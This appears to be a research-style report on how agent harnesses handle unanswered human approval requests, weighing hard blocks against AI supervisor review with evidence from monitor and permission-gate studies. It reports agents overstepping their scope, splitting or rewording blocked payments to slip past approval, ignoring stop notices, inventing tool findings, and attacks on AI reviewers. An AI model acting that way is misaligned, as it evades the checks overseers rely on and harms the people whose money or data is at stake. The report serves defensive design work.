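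Scarab-Runtime, a system for running groups of agents, documents two ways of handling unanswered approval requests that are hard to reconcile. Its *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* page says that if an operator doesn't answer in time (300 seconds for the built-in sensitive operation), the system automatically denies the request, returns a timeout error to the agent and logs the event. That makes the timeout a hard block, but the same page also says that approvals an operator doesn't handle go up the agent hierarchy, which would mean that AI agents review a request after the person has failed to answer it.

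In Scarab-Runtime's *Hierarchy and Escalations*, supervisor agents review requests before a person does. An agent that starts another agent becomes its parent and receives its requests. The parent can approve, refuse or redirect a request, or pass it further up, and only the agent at the top passes requests to a human. The parent is a questionable reviewer because it probably started the other agent to get a job done and has the same reason to favor approval. OpenAI separated reviewing actions from doing the task to avoid this.

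The sentence about unhandled approvals describes the closest that any of these four products comes to supervisor review after a human fails to respond. A company that wants this policy will probably have to build it from separate components, and results from Auto-review or auto mode will only partly apply to it.

Claude Code has recently moved one type of action in the opposite direction, from the classifier to the user. In September 2026, auto mode let the classifier decide whether Claude could delete critical folders, such as the user's home directory. Since version 2.1.281, Claude Code asks the user in a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the deletion and tells Claude what to do instead. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so a user who is still reading has time to decide. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code immediately denies further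 deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

That is a hard block, even though the product already had an AI reviewer. A user can change a setting to return the decision to the classifier, which then decides from the start. The hard block is one company's choice about one dangerous kind of command, so it doesn't settle how payments should be handled.

Anthropic has extended the AI reviewer's role by making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An October update announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the August announcement, so details from April may have changed.

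### What a supervisor agent may be allowed to do

A company can let a supervisor agent refuse an action, hold it for a person, narrow it or approve it, but doesn't have to grant all four powers.

If the supervisor agent refuses the transfer, the money stays where it is, as it would with a hard block, but the finance agent learns something about the payment, for example that the account number doesn't match. The log needs a separate status for this refusal, because no person refused and the request didn't simply expire.

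Holding keeps the request pending until a person is available. In Agent Mesh's sample program, the supervisor decides only if it rates its own confidence at 0.8 or higher, and otherwise notifies a person and leaves the request alone. The guidance also recommends referring a request to a person when:

- the tool is high-stakes, such as sending email or writing to a database
- the agent is making an unusual number of requests, or has no history
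- the request contains phrases common in attempts to manipulate a model, such as "pre-approved"

By these criteria, the $5,000 transfer would go to a person, however confident the supervisor agent was.

A supervisor agent that can only refuse or hold requests can't let through anything a hard block would have stopped. It can still help by sorting requests by urgency. For example, it might phone the on-call accountant about an electricity bill due at 06:00 and leave the other invoices until morning.

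*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* distinguishes two kinds of narrowing. The system can leave the action unchanged and restrict the agent's permissions, for example by limiting the payment tool to this one vendor. Or it can rewrite the action, for example by paying $1,000 now instead of $5,000. In that design, the agent receives the rewritten action as if it were the original. This is a bad idea for payments, because the finance agent could email the vendor that the whole invoice has been paid. The harness should report the change to the agent. Part payments also need a limit on their total, or five approvals of $1,000 in one night would add up to the $5,000 transfer that nobody approved.

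When the supervisor approves an action, in full or in a narrower form, the action runs without human approval, so approvals need the strictest limits. Claude Code has "hard denies", which are categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. These limits still depend on the classifier recognising that an action falls into one of the categories.

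Ordinary software can enforce a limit more reliably. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction such as "don't push", which the classifier treats as a reason to block an action. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the classifier no longer receives the instruction. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule, which the program applies before the classifier runs. For the same reason, the payment tool itself should reject any transfer that exceeds the night limit or goes to a new account, even if a supervisor agent approved it.

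### What the flag does

When the harness sends the request at 02:05, the flag shows the supervisor agent that no person has answered. Without it, the supervisor agent might assume that someone had looked at the payment and passed it on. The flag can also trigger a stricter policy, such as no payments to new accounts. That policy has to be in the supervisor agent's instructions, because a flag they don't mention may make no difference to the decision.

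After the decision, the flag marks the record as a supervisor agent's. Agent Mesh stores the supervisor's reasons and confidence, and lists the approver as "agent:supervisor", while a person's approval appears under a network address. But the program that sends the decision supplies the approver's name, and can leave it blank. Agent Mesh then fills in a network address, so the log would show a supervisor agent's approval in the same form as a person's. The harness should write the flag itself, based on the credentials used to send the decision, and keep it with the payment record, where an auditor will find it.

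The flag can also start a later review by a person. Codex and Claude Code each have a list of actions a user can retry, but it contains only denials, which helps users resume blocked work. After a night of supervisor review, the director most needs to see the approvals, because those led to payments. A useful entry would show the payment, the supervisor agent's reasons, the facts it had at the time, and any way to reverse the payment.

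OpenAI reviews some Codex activity after the fact. When security software reports unusual behaviour, an AI triage agent examines the logs, including the approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team. This process starts with an alert, so it could miss a wrong payment that looked normal. Flagging every request that a supervisor agent handled would put that payment on the director's list.

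A flag that nobody has to clear doesn't change the action. If the supervisor agent approves the transfer at 02:05 and the flag goes into a log, the vendor receives the same $5,000 at the same time as it would without the flag. The company has to attach a consequence to the flag. It could schedule approved payments for 09:00 and let the director cancel them before then, although this delays the payment. It could also pay immediately and block further payments to that vendor until someone clears the flag. That would stop a fraudster from collecting $5,000 every night, but it wouldn't recover the first payment. Either arrangement needs a named person to check the flags, since they can otherwise pile up unread.

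### When the supervisor agent fails

The supervisor agent may not answer either. Its provider may be offline, the evidence may be too long for the agent to process, or the harness may be unable to read its reply. OpenAI says Codex doesn't run the action if it can't prepare the review, the review session fails, the reply is unreadable or the reviewer takes too long.

Claude Code distinguishes more kinds of failure. If the classifier is overloaded or too slow, the action doesn't run, and Claude usually tries again after a few seconds. If a separate safety check refuses to process the classifier's request, Anthropic denies the action and tells Claude that the denial isn't a judgment about the action's safety. These denials don't count toward the limit of three in a row, which makes sense because the limit is meant to detect an agent that keeps proposing bad actions, and a failure in the reviewer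 isn't evidence of that.

If the conversation has become too long for the classifier, Claude Code asks the user when it can. Anthropic's *Error reference* records that in May 2026, an unattended session stopped at this point. By November, the action still didn't run, but the session usually continued with other work. When Anthropic's servers carry out the review, Claude Code also ends the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Before version 2.1.280, it didn't do this, so an agent could keep sending actions to a reviewer that wasn't working.

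Claude Code also denies an action if an add-on has changed it since the review. That rule would block the transfer if an add-on changed the account number after the supervisor agent approved the payment.

The supervisor agent needs its own time limit. Agent Mesh's reference supervisor applies fixed rules almost instantly. It consults a language model only when no rule matches, and that takes about 20 seconds, so one minute would be a reasonable limit for the transfer. If the supervisor agent hasn't decided by 02:06, the harness should stop waiting and refuse any approval that arrives later.

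The company could then try a second supervisor agent from another provider. That may help during an outage, but any backup can fail too. The last step has to work without an answer from anyone, so the harness must run the payment, reject it or hold it. If it ran the payment, an outage at the AI provider would release every waiting transfer, and an attacker could get a fraudulent one through by overloading the supervisor agent. The last step therefore has to be a rejection or a hold. A hold needs a named person and a deadline, such as the director at 09:00, and the harness must reject the payment if the deadline passes. Otherwise the payment could wait indefinitely.

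## How well do supervisor agents judge compared with people?

A supervisor agent that answers in time can still be wrong. Its miss rate is the share of bad actions it approves, and its false denial rate is the share of acceptable actions it refuses. Both rates are needed to assess a reviewer, because it could get a miss rate of zero by refusing every action, or a false denial rate of zero by approving every action.

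The evidence on both rates comes from programming agents and simulated personal assistants, since nobody seems to have published figures for an agent that takes over payments at night. Some of it comes from companies that sell the reviewer they tested.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest comparison with people comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and its auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own code at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

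Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode refused 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode refused | Auto mode approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
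| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two cells follow by subtraction. If either the tester or auto mode could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. In this setting, having a person check after the AI reviewer would have stopped very few additional commands. Both would have let 110 dangerous commands through.

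The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they also became less careful over time in their own work, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when fresh. They had little reason to care what happened to a test environment, and one odd command among many ordinary ones is easy to miss. The kind of request also seems to matter. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts about individual actions, most of which are probably harmless, but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

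The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a finance director would catch a fraudulent transfer. The director has the company's money at stake and may get only a few payment requests a week. Anthropic also gives no false denial rate for this experiment, which counted only responses to dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### What auto mode gets wrong on real work

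Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports rates for both kinds of error. Auto mode had a false denial rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. This error would matter a great deal for the 02:00 transfer, since "pay the vendors when invoices fall due" is similarly loose consent.

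Auto mode decides in two stages, and the error rates for each stage show how far a designer can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other.

| | Miss rate, 52 real cases | False denial rate, 10,000 real actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first filter, told to lean toward blocking | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages, with reasoning about what the filter blocked | 17% | 0.4% |

The second row is probably the better choice for a programmer at a keyboard, because a reviewer that blocked one good action in twelve would be a constant nuisance. But when approval for a payment has already timed out, wrongly refusing it has the same result as a hard block. A company adding supervisor review as a fallback could therefore accept many more false denials than Anthropic does in order to let fewer bad actions through.

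Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

Anthropic later compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

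This comparison is useful because it covers real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, auto mode's percentage would fall even if the harm done stayed the same.

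### The outside tests

Two outside organisations tested auto mode against deliberate attacks, and Anthropic published the results. In a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Improving a reviewer can introduce new errors, so a company that updates its supervisor agent should repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

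Apollo Research has a commercial interest in its test results. Its *AI Agent Monitoring* presents Watcher, a tool the company is building to monitor coding agents. Apollo gains if customers decide AI monitoring is worth paying for, although it would also gain from finding faults in somebody else's product.

Anthropic commissioned the second tester, Trajectory Labs. It tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

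The zero is weak evidence about the reviewer, because an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even with every permission check turned off. The main agent resisted nearly all of them on its own, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch. The reviewer could have made more of a difference in the Codex results, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the test can't separate the sandbox's effect from the reviewer's.

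A fixed set of attacks is also easier to withstand than an attacker who keeps trying. Within the month, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked against auto mode 80% of the time.

### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, which sells Codex, tested Auto-review on two very different kinds of material. The first was a sample of requests from the company's own use in March 2026 that users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them.

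This 0.9% is a false denial rate only if the users were right to approve the commands. Trębacz and colleagues say that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding them. If some of those approvals were mistakes, Auto-review repeated most of them, and each repetition raised its score. The figure is good evidence that Auto-review rarely blocks commands that users would approve.

Real traffic at OpenAI contained too few dangerous actions to measure how often Auto-review misses them, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested it on synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than the user asked, and 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases.

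The second figure depends heavily on what counts as an attack. It covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate dropped to 90.2%. They attribute this mainly to cases too minor to deserve a denial, and say researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They may well be right, but a change in labelling could then move the miss rate from under 1% to almost 10%.

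Synthetic cases also differ from live traffic. Their writers know the cases are supposed to be dangerous, so the danger may be more obvious than in practice, where an overeager action tends to look like sensible work. Synthetic sets don't measure how common bad requests are, either. If only one request in 10,000 is bad, a reviewer that denies 90.3% of bad requests, as in the test cases, approves about one bad action in every 100,000 requests. The 90.3% denial rate therefore doesn't mean that 9.7% of the actions approved at OpenAI were harmful.

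### Why another study ranks people above automated review

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) seems to contradict Anthropic's study. Yan, who had no institutional or employer funding, analysed results from 113 people recruited from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

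One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which Claude Sonnet 5 handled some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
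|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 142 of 238 (59.6%) | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 97 of 245 (39.6%) |
| Requests each person answered | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

On these numbers, people deciding alone did slightly better than automated review, while in Anthropic's experiment automated review did much better than people. The results differ because of who made the decisions. Yan's model could allow an action or pass it to the participant, but it couldn't refuse one. It decided once on each action before the study started, and those decisions applied to everyone in the group. It allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participants, so 440 of the group's 792 decisions went to a person.

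The ten included all seven overreach actions, so people made all 308 decisions about overreach in the automated group. Both the 53.9% and the 59.6% are therefore human scores. Yan's main tests compared standing rules with the other two designs, and the difference between those two may be due to chance. The participants with automated review also knew that the assistant would ask them about actions it was unsure of, and they still approved 46% of the overreach.

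The model's sorting was much better than the people's decisions. If it had refused the ten actions instead of passing them on, it would have blocked all seven overreach actions, a miss rate of zero, and three of the 11 necessary ones, a false denial rate of 27%. Those three were booking a $35 ride to the airport, throwing away a promotional email and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Seven bad actions with one verdict each are far too few to establish either rate, but the result is in the same direction as Anthropic's.

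Yan's study is therefore better evidence about handing hard cases back to people than about how well a model judges. When the reviewer passes a doubtful request to a person who then approves it, the action goes ahead just as if the reviewer had approved it.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules. Those rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People find it hard to decide before they have seen the case, and a finance director setting out in advance what a supervisor agent may approve might too. But an "ask" rule doesn't help at 02:05, when the director has already failed to answer.

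### How good people are depends on the request

Yan's participants blocked more than half of the overreach actions, while Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven. A third experiment, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), helps explain such a difference. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. They were in four groups of 20, and each successive group got more help.

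| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

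Giving reviewers better information cut the miss rate by more than half, and most of the gain came from adding facts. The last step only rearranged those facts and may have had no effect, since the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero. Reviewers who saw more information also took about twice as long and rejected a few more good requests.

For the $5,000 transfer, a request that shows the account number, the vendor register and the night's earlier payments could improve the director's judgment more than another reminder would. Differences in the evidence shown also make it harder to compare people with supervisor agents. A supervisor agent that receives a full file may judge better than a person who gets one line on a phone, but some of that advantage comes from the extra evidence.

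These volunteers also had an unusual incentive to look closely, because half of the requests were bad, and people who see bad requests that often soon learn to expect them. Seven of Yan's 18 requests were also bad. Anthropic's experiment had one bad request per session, which is much closer to working life, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* itself warns that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare. The volunteers' results are best read as showing what people can do with good information and their full attention.

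### When the instructions are vague

AI reviewers do far worse when nobody has specified what the agent may do. AmPermBench, a set of 128 computer administration tasks from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, was the first test to show this. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test auto mode as it stood in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

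The tasks are ordinary, loosely worded requests. A user might say "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" on a system where similar jobs belong to other people. For each task, an answer key lists what the agent may touch. The agent attempted 142 changes to things outside that list, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Of the 115 changes, 51 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. These weren't errors of judgment, because they never reached the classifier, and a hard block placed at the same point would have missed them too. The classifier approved 64 of the 91 forbidden changes it did review, or 70.3%. It also refused 22 of 69 permitted changes, a false denial rate of 31.9%.

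Ji and colleagues say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They built the benchmark as a stress test, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and another Claude model did the labelling. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

Both the model and the product have changed since April, but a later test suggests that the weakness remains. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93%, and that of Qwen Code, another programming agent, approved 80%. None of the three refused forbidden actions at a clearly different rate from permitted ones.

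Yang and colleagues then looked at why, and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer about this limit.

The researchers added a sentence to each request stating the missing limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again.

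| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Miss rate, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| False denial rate, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| False denial rate, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, although the drop in Codex's false denials, from 10% to 3%, could be chance. This is unusual because making a reviewer stricter normally reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A company writing its own limits will leave gaps, and nobody has tested how much those gaps matter.

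Using a more capable reviewer did not make up for the missing sentence. With the original requests, it raised Codex's misses from 77 to 82 out of 84. OpenAI had found that more capable models were better at judging both risk and what the user intended. The two results may be compatible, because a more capable model can reason more accurately about a rule it has been given but can't know a rule the user hasn't stated.

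Yang and colleagues also gave nine models the same test on the recorded actions, and found that extra evidence reduced misses overall only when the limits were stated. With the original requests, adding the results of the agent's earlier commands and the current details of each target cut false denials from 25% to 16%, but left the miss rate at about 60%. With the limits stated, the same additions cut the miss rate from 9% to 1%. For the transfer, this means a supervisor agent needs the company's payment limits first, and the invoice and vendor records will then help it apply them.

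Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that a supervisor agent will enforce it. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. When explaining these approvals, it usually mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible. A supervisor agent could reason the same way about a $5,000 payment at a company that moves millions, which is another reason to enforce the night limit in ordinary software.

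AI reviewers can also give different verdicts on the same action. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. A company that tests its supervisor agent only once may, by chance, get a better result than the agent usually achieves.

When the agents themselves received the limits at the start of a task, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The finance agent should therefore have the same payment rules as its supervisor, so that fewer bad requests reach the gate.

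No human reviewers did the AmPermBench tasks. An outsider who didn't know the missing rule would presumably miss many of the same actions, but the person who set the task might not. If a company is withholding payment from Hallam Supplies over a dispute that nobody has written down, the finance director will refuse the transfer, but a supervisor agent will see only an unpaid invoice. The testers and volunteers in the human experiments were also outsiders, so their results may understate how well the person who set the task would judge, though after a timeout that person is not there to decide.

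### When the alternative is that nothing runs

All of these studies compare an AI reviewer with a person, attentive or tired, or with no reviewer at all. After a timeout, no person has responded, so the choice is between the supervisor agent and a hard block. A hard block has a miss rate of zero and a false denial rate of 100%, because it stops every request. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, fewer than the testers' 910, but a hard block would have let through none.

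The number of mistakes a supervisor agent makes also depends on how many of the unanswered requests are bad. The table below shows the expected mistakes for 1,000 unanswered requests. The second row uses auto mode's 11% miss rate on clearly dangerous commands and its 0.4% false denial rate on staff traffic. The third uses the 54% and 37% rates that Yang and colleagues found for Claude Code on vague instructions. These rates come from programming work, so the results are only illustrative.

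| | If 10 of the 1,000 are bad | If 100 of the 1,000 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | 0 bad actions run, 990 good ones stop | 0 bad actions run, 900 good ones stop |
| Supervisor agent, clear cases | 1 bad action runs, 4 good ones stop | 11 bad actions run, 4 good ones stop |
| Supervisor agent, vague instructions | 5 bad actions run, 366 good ones stop | 54 bad actions run, 333 good ones stop |

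When cases are clear and few requests are bad, the supervisor agent approves nearly a thousand good actions that automatic rejection would stop, along with one bad one. When its instructions are vague, it stops more than a third of the good actions and lets through half of the bad ones. Many of the payments that automatic rejection stops would only be late, because someone can approve them in the morning.

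The comparison with people does matter for a different decision, whether to wake somebody else. If the on-call accountant would approve almost anything at 02:05 to get back to sleep, a supervisor agent might well be more careful.

Requests that time out may also differ from the ones in these studies. If a director sets strange requests aside to check later and they expire, the supervisor agent will get a disproportionate number of odd cases. It will get fewer of them if people ignore requests because they look routine. Night-time requests may come mainly from scheduled jobs, with no recent conversation to show what anybody wanted.

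The design of the approval gate can also leave the supervisor agent with more ambiguous cases. AWS recommends putting automated filters ahead of the human reviewers, so that people receive only "the genuinely ambiguous cases". If those people don't answer in time, these cases go to the supervisor agent, and the AmPermBench results become a better guide to its performance than the 89% figure.

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to compare a hard block with supervisor review on requests that people failed to answer. Yan's study is the closest match, because it tested the same actions under different approval designs and counted both the overreach and the useful work that each design allowed. But it had no timeout, and its participants answered every request.

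## How can a hard block weaken the approval process?

A hard block never approves a bad payment, but it stops people and agents from finishing their work, and both may respond by bypassing the approval gate. It can also put false refusals in the log, let harm continue while nobody acts, and give an attacker a way to halt the company's business.

### People remove the gate

Suppose the finance team arrives at 08:00 and finds that eleven payments expired overnight. Each one needs a new request, and two vendors have already complained. After a few weeks of this, somebody raises the approval threshold from $1,000 to $10,000. The $5,000 transfer to Hallam Supplies now goes out at 02:00 without an approval request, and so would a payment on a forged invoice for the same amount. The new threshold also applies at noon, when the director is at work and could have checked the payment.

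Many programmers have similarly loosened the controls on their own agents. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an "allow rule" for Bash, the program that runs typed commands. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter permits nearly everything too, because it runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files or sends data anywhere. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

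Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex in "yolo" mode, with the checks off. These users work at an AI company, so they probably knew the risk.

Both sets of figures cover frequent prompts in general, without separating out timeouts, and both companies published them while presenting an AI reviewer as the remedy. A hard block after a timeout might put less pressure on people than a prompt does, because an expired request interrupts nobody, or more pressure, because it can waste a night's work when a prompt takes only a click. The payroll company Gusto is a closer case. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, its programmers' work across several projects used to stall while agents waited for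 access to folders, and fatigue with prompts was driving engineers to bypass the checks. This is a customer story chosen by the seller, so it shows only that the problem occurs.

A company can reduce the temptation by making a narrow exception easier to get than a broad one. Expired requests show where exceptions would help. If, for two months, the director approves every expired Hallam payment the next morning, the company could let the agent pay that vendor's registered account without asking, up to a monthly limit. The director should have to approve the new rule, and it should lapse after a few months unless somebody renews it.

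The people whose work the approval gate blocks shouldn't be able to loosen it without someone else's agreement. Software can also ignore allow rules that are too broad. For example, Claude Code's auto mode suspends any allow rule that would let an agent run arbitrary code, and restores it when the user leaves that mode.

### The agent keeps trying

After a hard block, the finance agent still has an unpaid invoice and an instruction to pay it. It could keep resending or rewording the request, which would wear reviewers down. It could also try to bypass them by looking for another tool that moves money or by splitting the payment. The company requires approval only for payments over $1,000, so the agent could settle the invoice with five payments of $1,000 without asking for approval.

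Users often want an agent to persist. Trębacz and colleagues report that after more than half of denials, Codex finds an acceptable solution. But those denials come with reasons, and there is often a safer way to do the job. When a payment request times out, the agent lacks only a person's answer, and changing the payment won't provide one. If the agent keeps looking for a solution at 02:06, it will find only ways to pay without approval. OpenAI also watches for attempts to game its reviewer, and its limit on repeated denials is partly meant to prevent them.

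An agent can take a worse route even when nobody has refused anything. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Claude was apparently just trying to finish the job by the next available means, and a finance agent might do the same after a timeout.

A more informative notification can reduce the repetition. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five small Qwen models on simulated customer-service work for a shop, an airline and a phone company. A guard checked each proposed action against written rules. When an action was blocked, some agents received only a notice that it had not run, while others also received the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

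| | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions the agents attempted | 620 | 526 |
| Attempts per action | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Actions that later ran after the agent met the missing requirement | 34 | 48 |

The hint helped, but the agents still repeated many blocked actions. The difference in overall task success between the two groups may be due to chance. The agents could also ask a simulated customer, whereas the most useful hint at 02:05 is to wait until 08:00.

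The effect of wording also varies by model. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the answers to some questions from a search index and had the search tool refuse instead of returning irrelevant text. When the refusal included a short explanation, Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted that it didn't know the answer in 57% of cases on average. Adding a suggestion to try another search or answer "unknown" raised this to 81%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 admitted not knowing in only about 3% of cases after the explanation, and mostly kept answering, often from memory. An instruction in their system prompt, which a model receives before it starts, worked better, at 17%.

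Nobody had told the models not to answer from memory, so they weren't disobeying, but their behavior is a reason to put the rule about expired requests in the finance agent's standing instructions as well as in the notification. More worryingly, in 72% of the wrong answers that another model, Search-R1, gave after a refusal, its reasoning mentioned a finding that the tool had never returned. A finance agent with this fault might tell Hallam Supplies that the money was on its way, so the harness should check any such message against the payment record before sending it.

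*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested something closer to a prohibition, a server notice telling AI agents to disconnect. Four commercial models obeyed in 55% to 100% of the trials in which they received the notice. A notice to stop partway through a task worked much less well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ignored it in all 40 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time.

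The two OpenAI models always mentioned the notice when it came as a separate message, though they then carried on working, and never mentioned it when it came at the end of a command's output. Munirathinam also had the harness end the run as soon as the notice appeared, which worked in all 120 trials across six models. The models are old and the trials few, but the results support sending the notice as a separate message and having the harness enforce it.

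No published test seems to have measured whether current models respect an expired approval request. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studied when agents ask for permission, but agents that asked always received a "yes", never a refusal or silence. Three models followed explicit written rules with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, which supports using a plain rule such as "an expired request is not permission". All ten models asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging somebody else's proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A company should therefore let requests expire in a test system and see what its agent does, rather than rely on asking the agent how it would respond.

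The limit on retries also has to cover altered versions of the same payment. If the harness looks only for identical requests, it will treat a payment of $4,999 as new. Matching requests by vendor and invoice number would catch that payment, and also five instalments of $1,000, as long as every tool that can move money goes through the same check.

### Silence goes into the record as a refusal

Suppose the company receives 200 payment requests in a month. The director answers 150 of them, approving 147 and refusing 3. The other 50 expire at night. If the log stores every expiry as a denial, it will show 53 denials for the month, even though the director refused only 3 requests.

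| | Expiries recorded separately | Expiries recorded as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a recorded decision | 150 | 200 |
| Refusals | 3 | 53 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 26.5% |

The false refusals can hide careless approval. Under IMDA's test for careless reviewing, a refusal rate of 2% might prompt somebody to check on the director, but a rate of 26.5% makes the director look strict. The log may also show a five-minute response time for each expired request, as if the director had spent that long considering it.

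The log does more damage if the company uses it to write rules for a supervisor agent or to train one. Of the 53 recorded refusals, 50 happened because people were asleep. A model trained on them could learn that night-time payments are bad, or that Hallam Supplies is suspicious because its invoices arrive in the evening. It would then refuse good payments, and those refusals could become examples for the next version. The three real refusals, which show what the director objects to, would make up only a small part of the training data.

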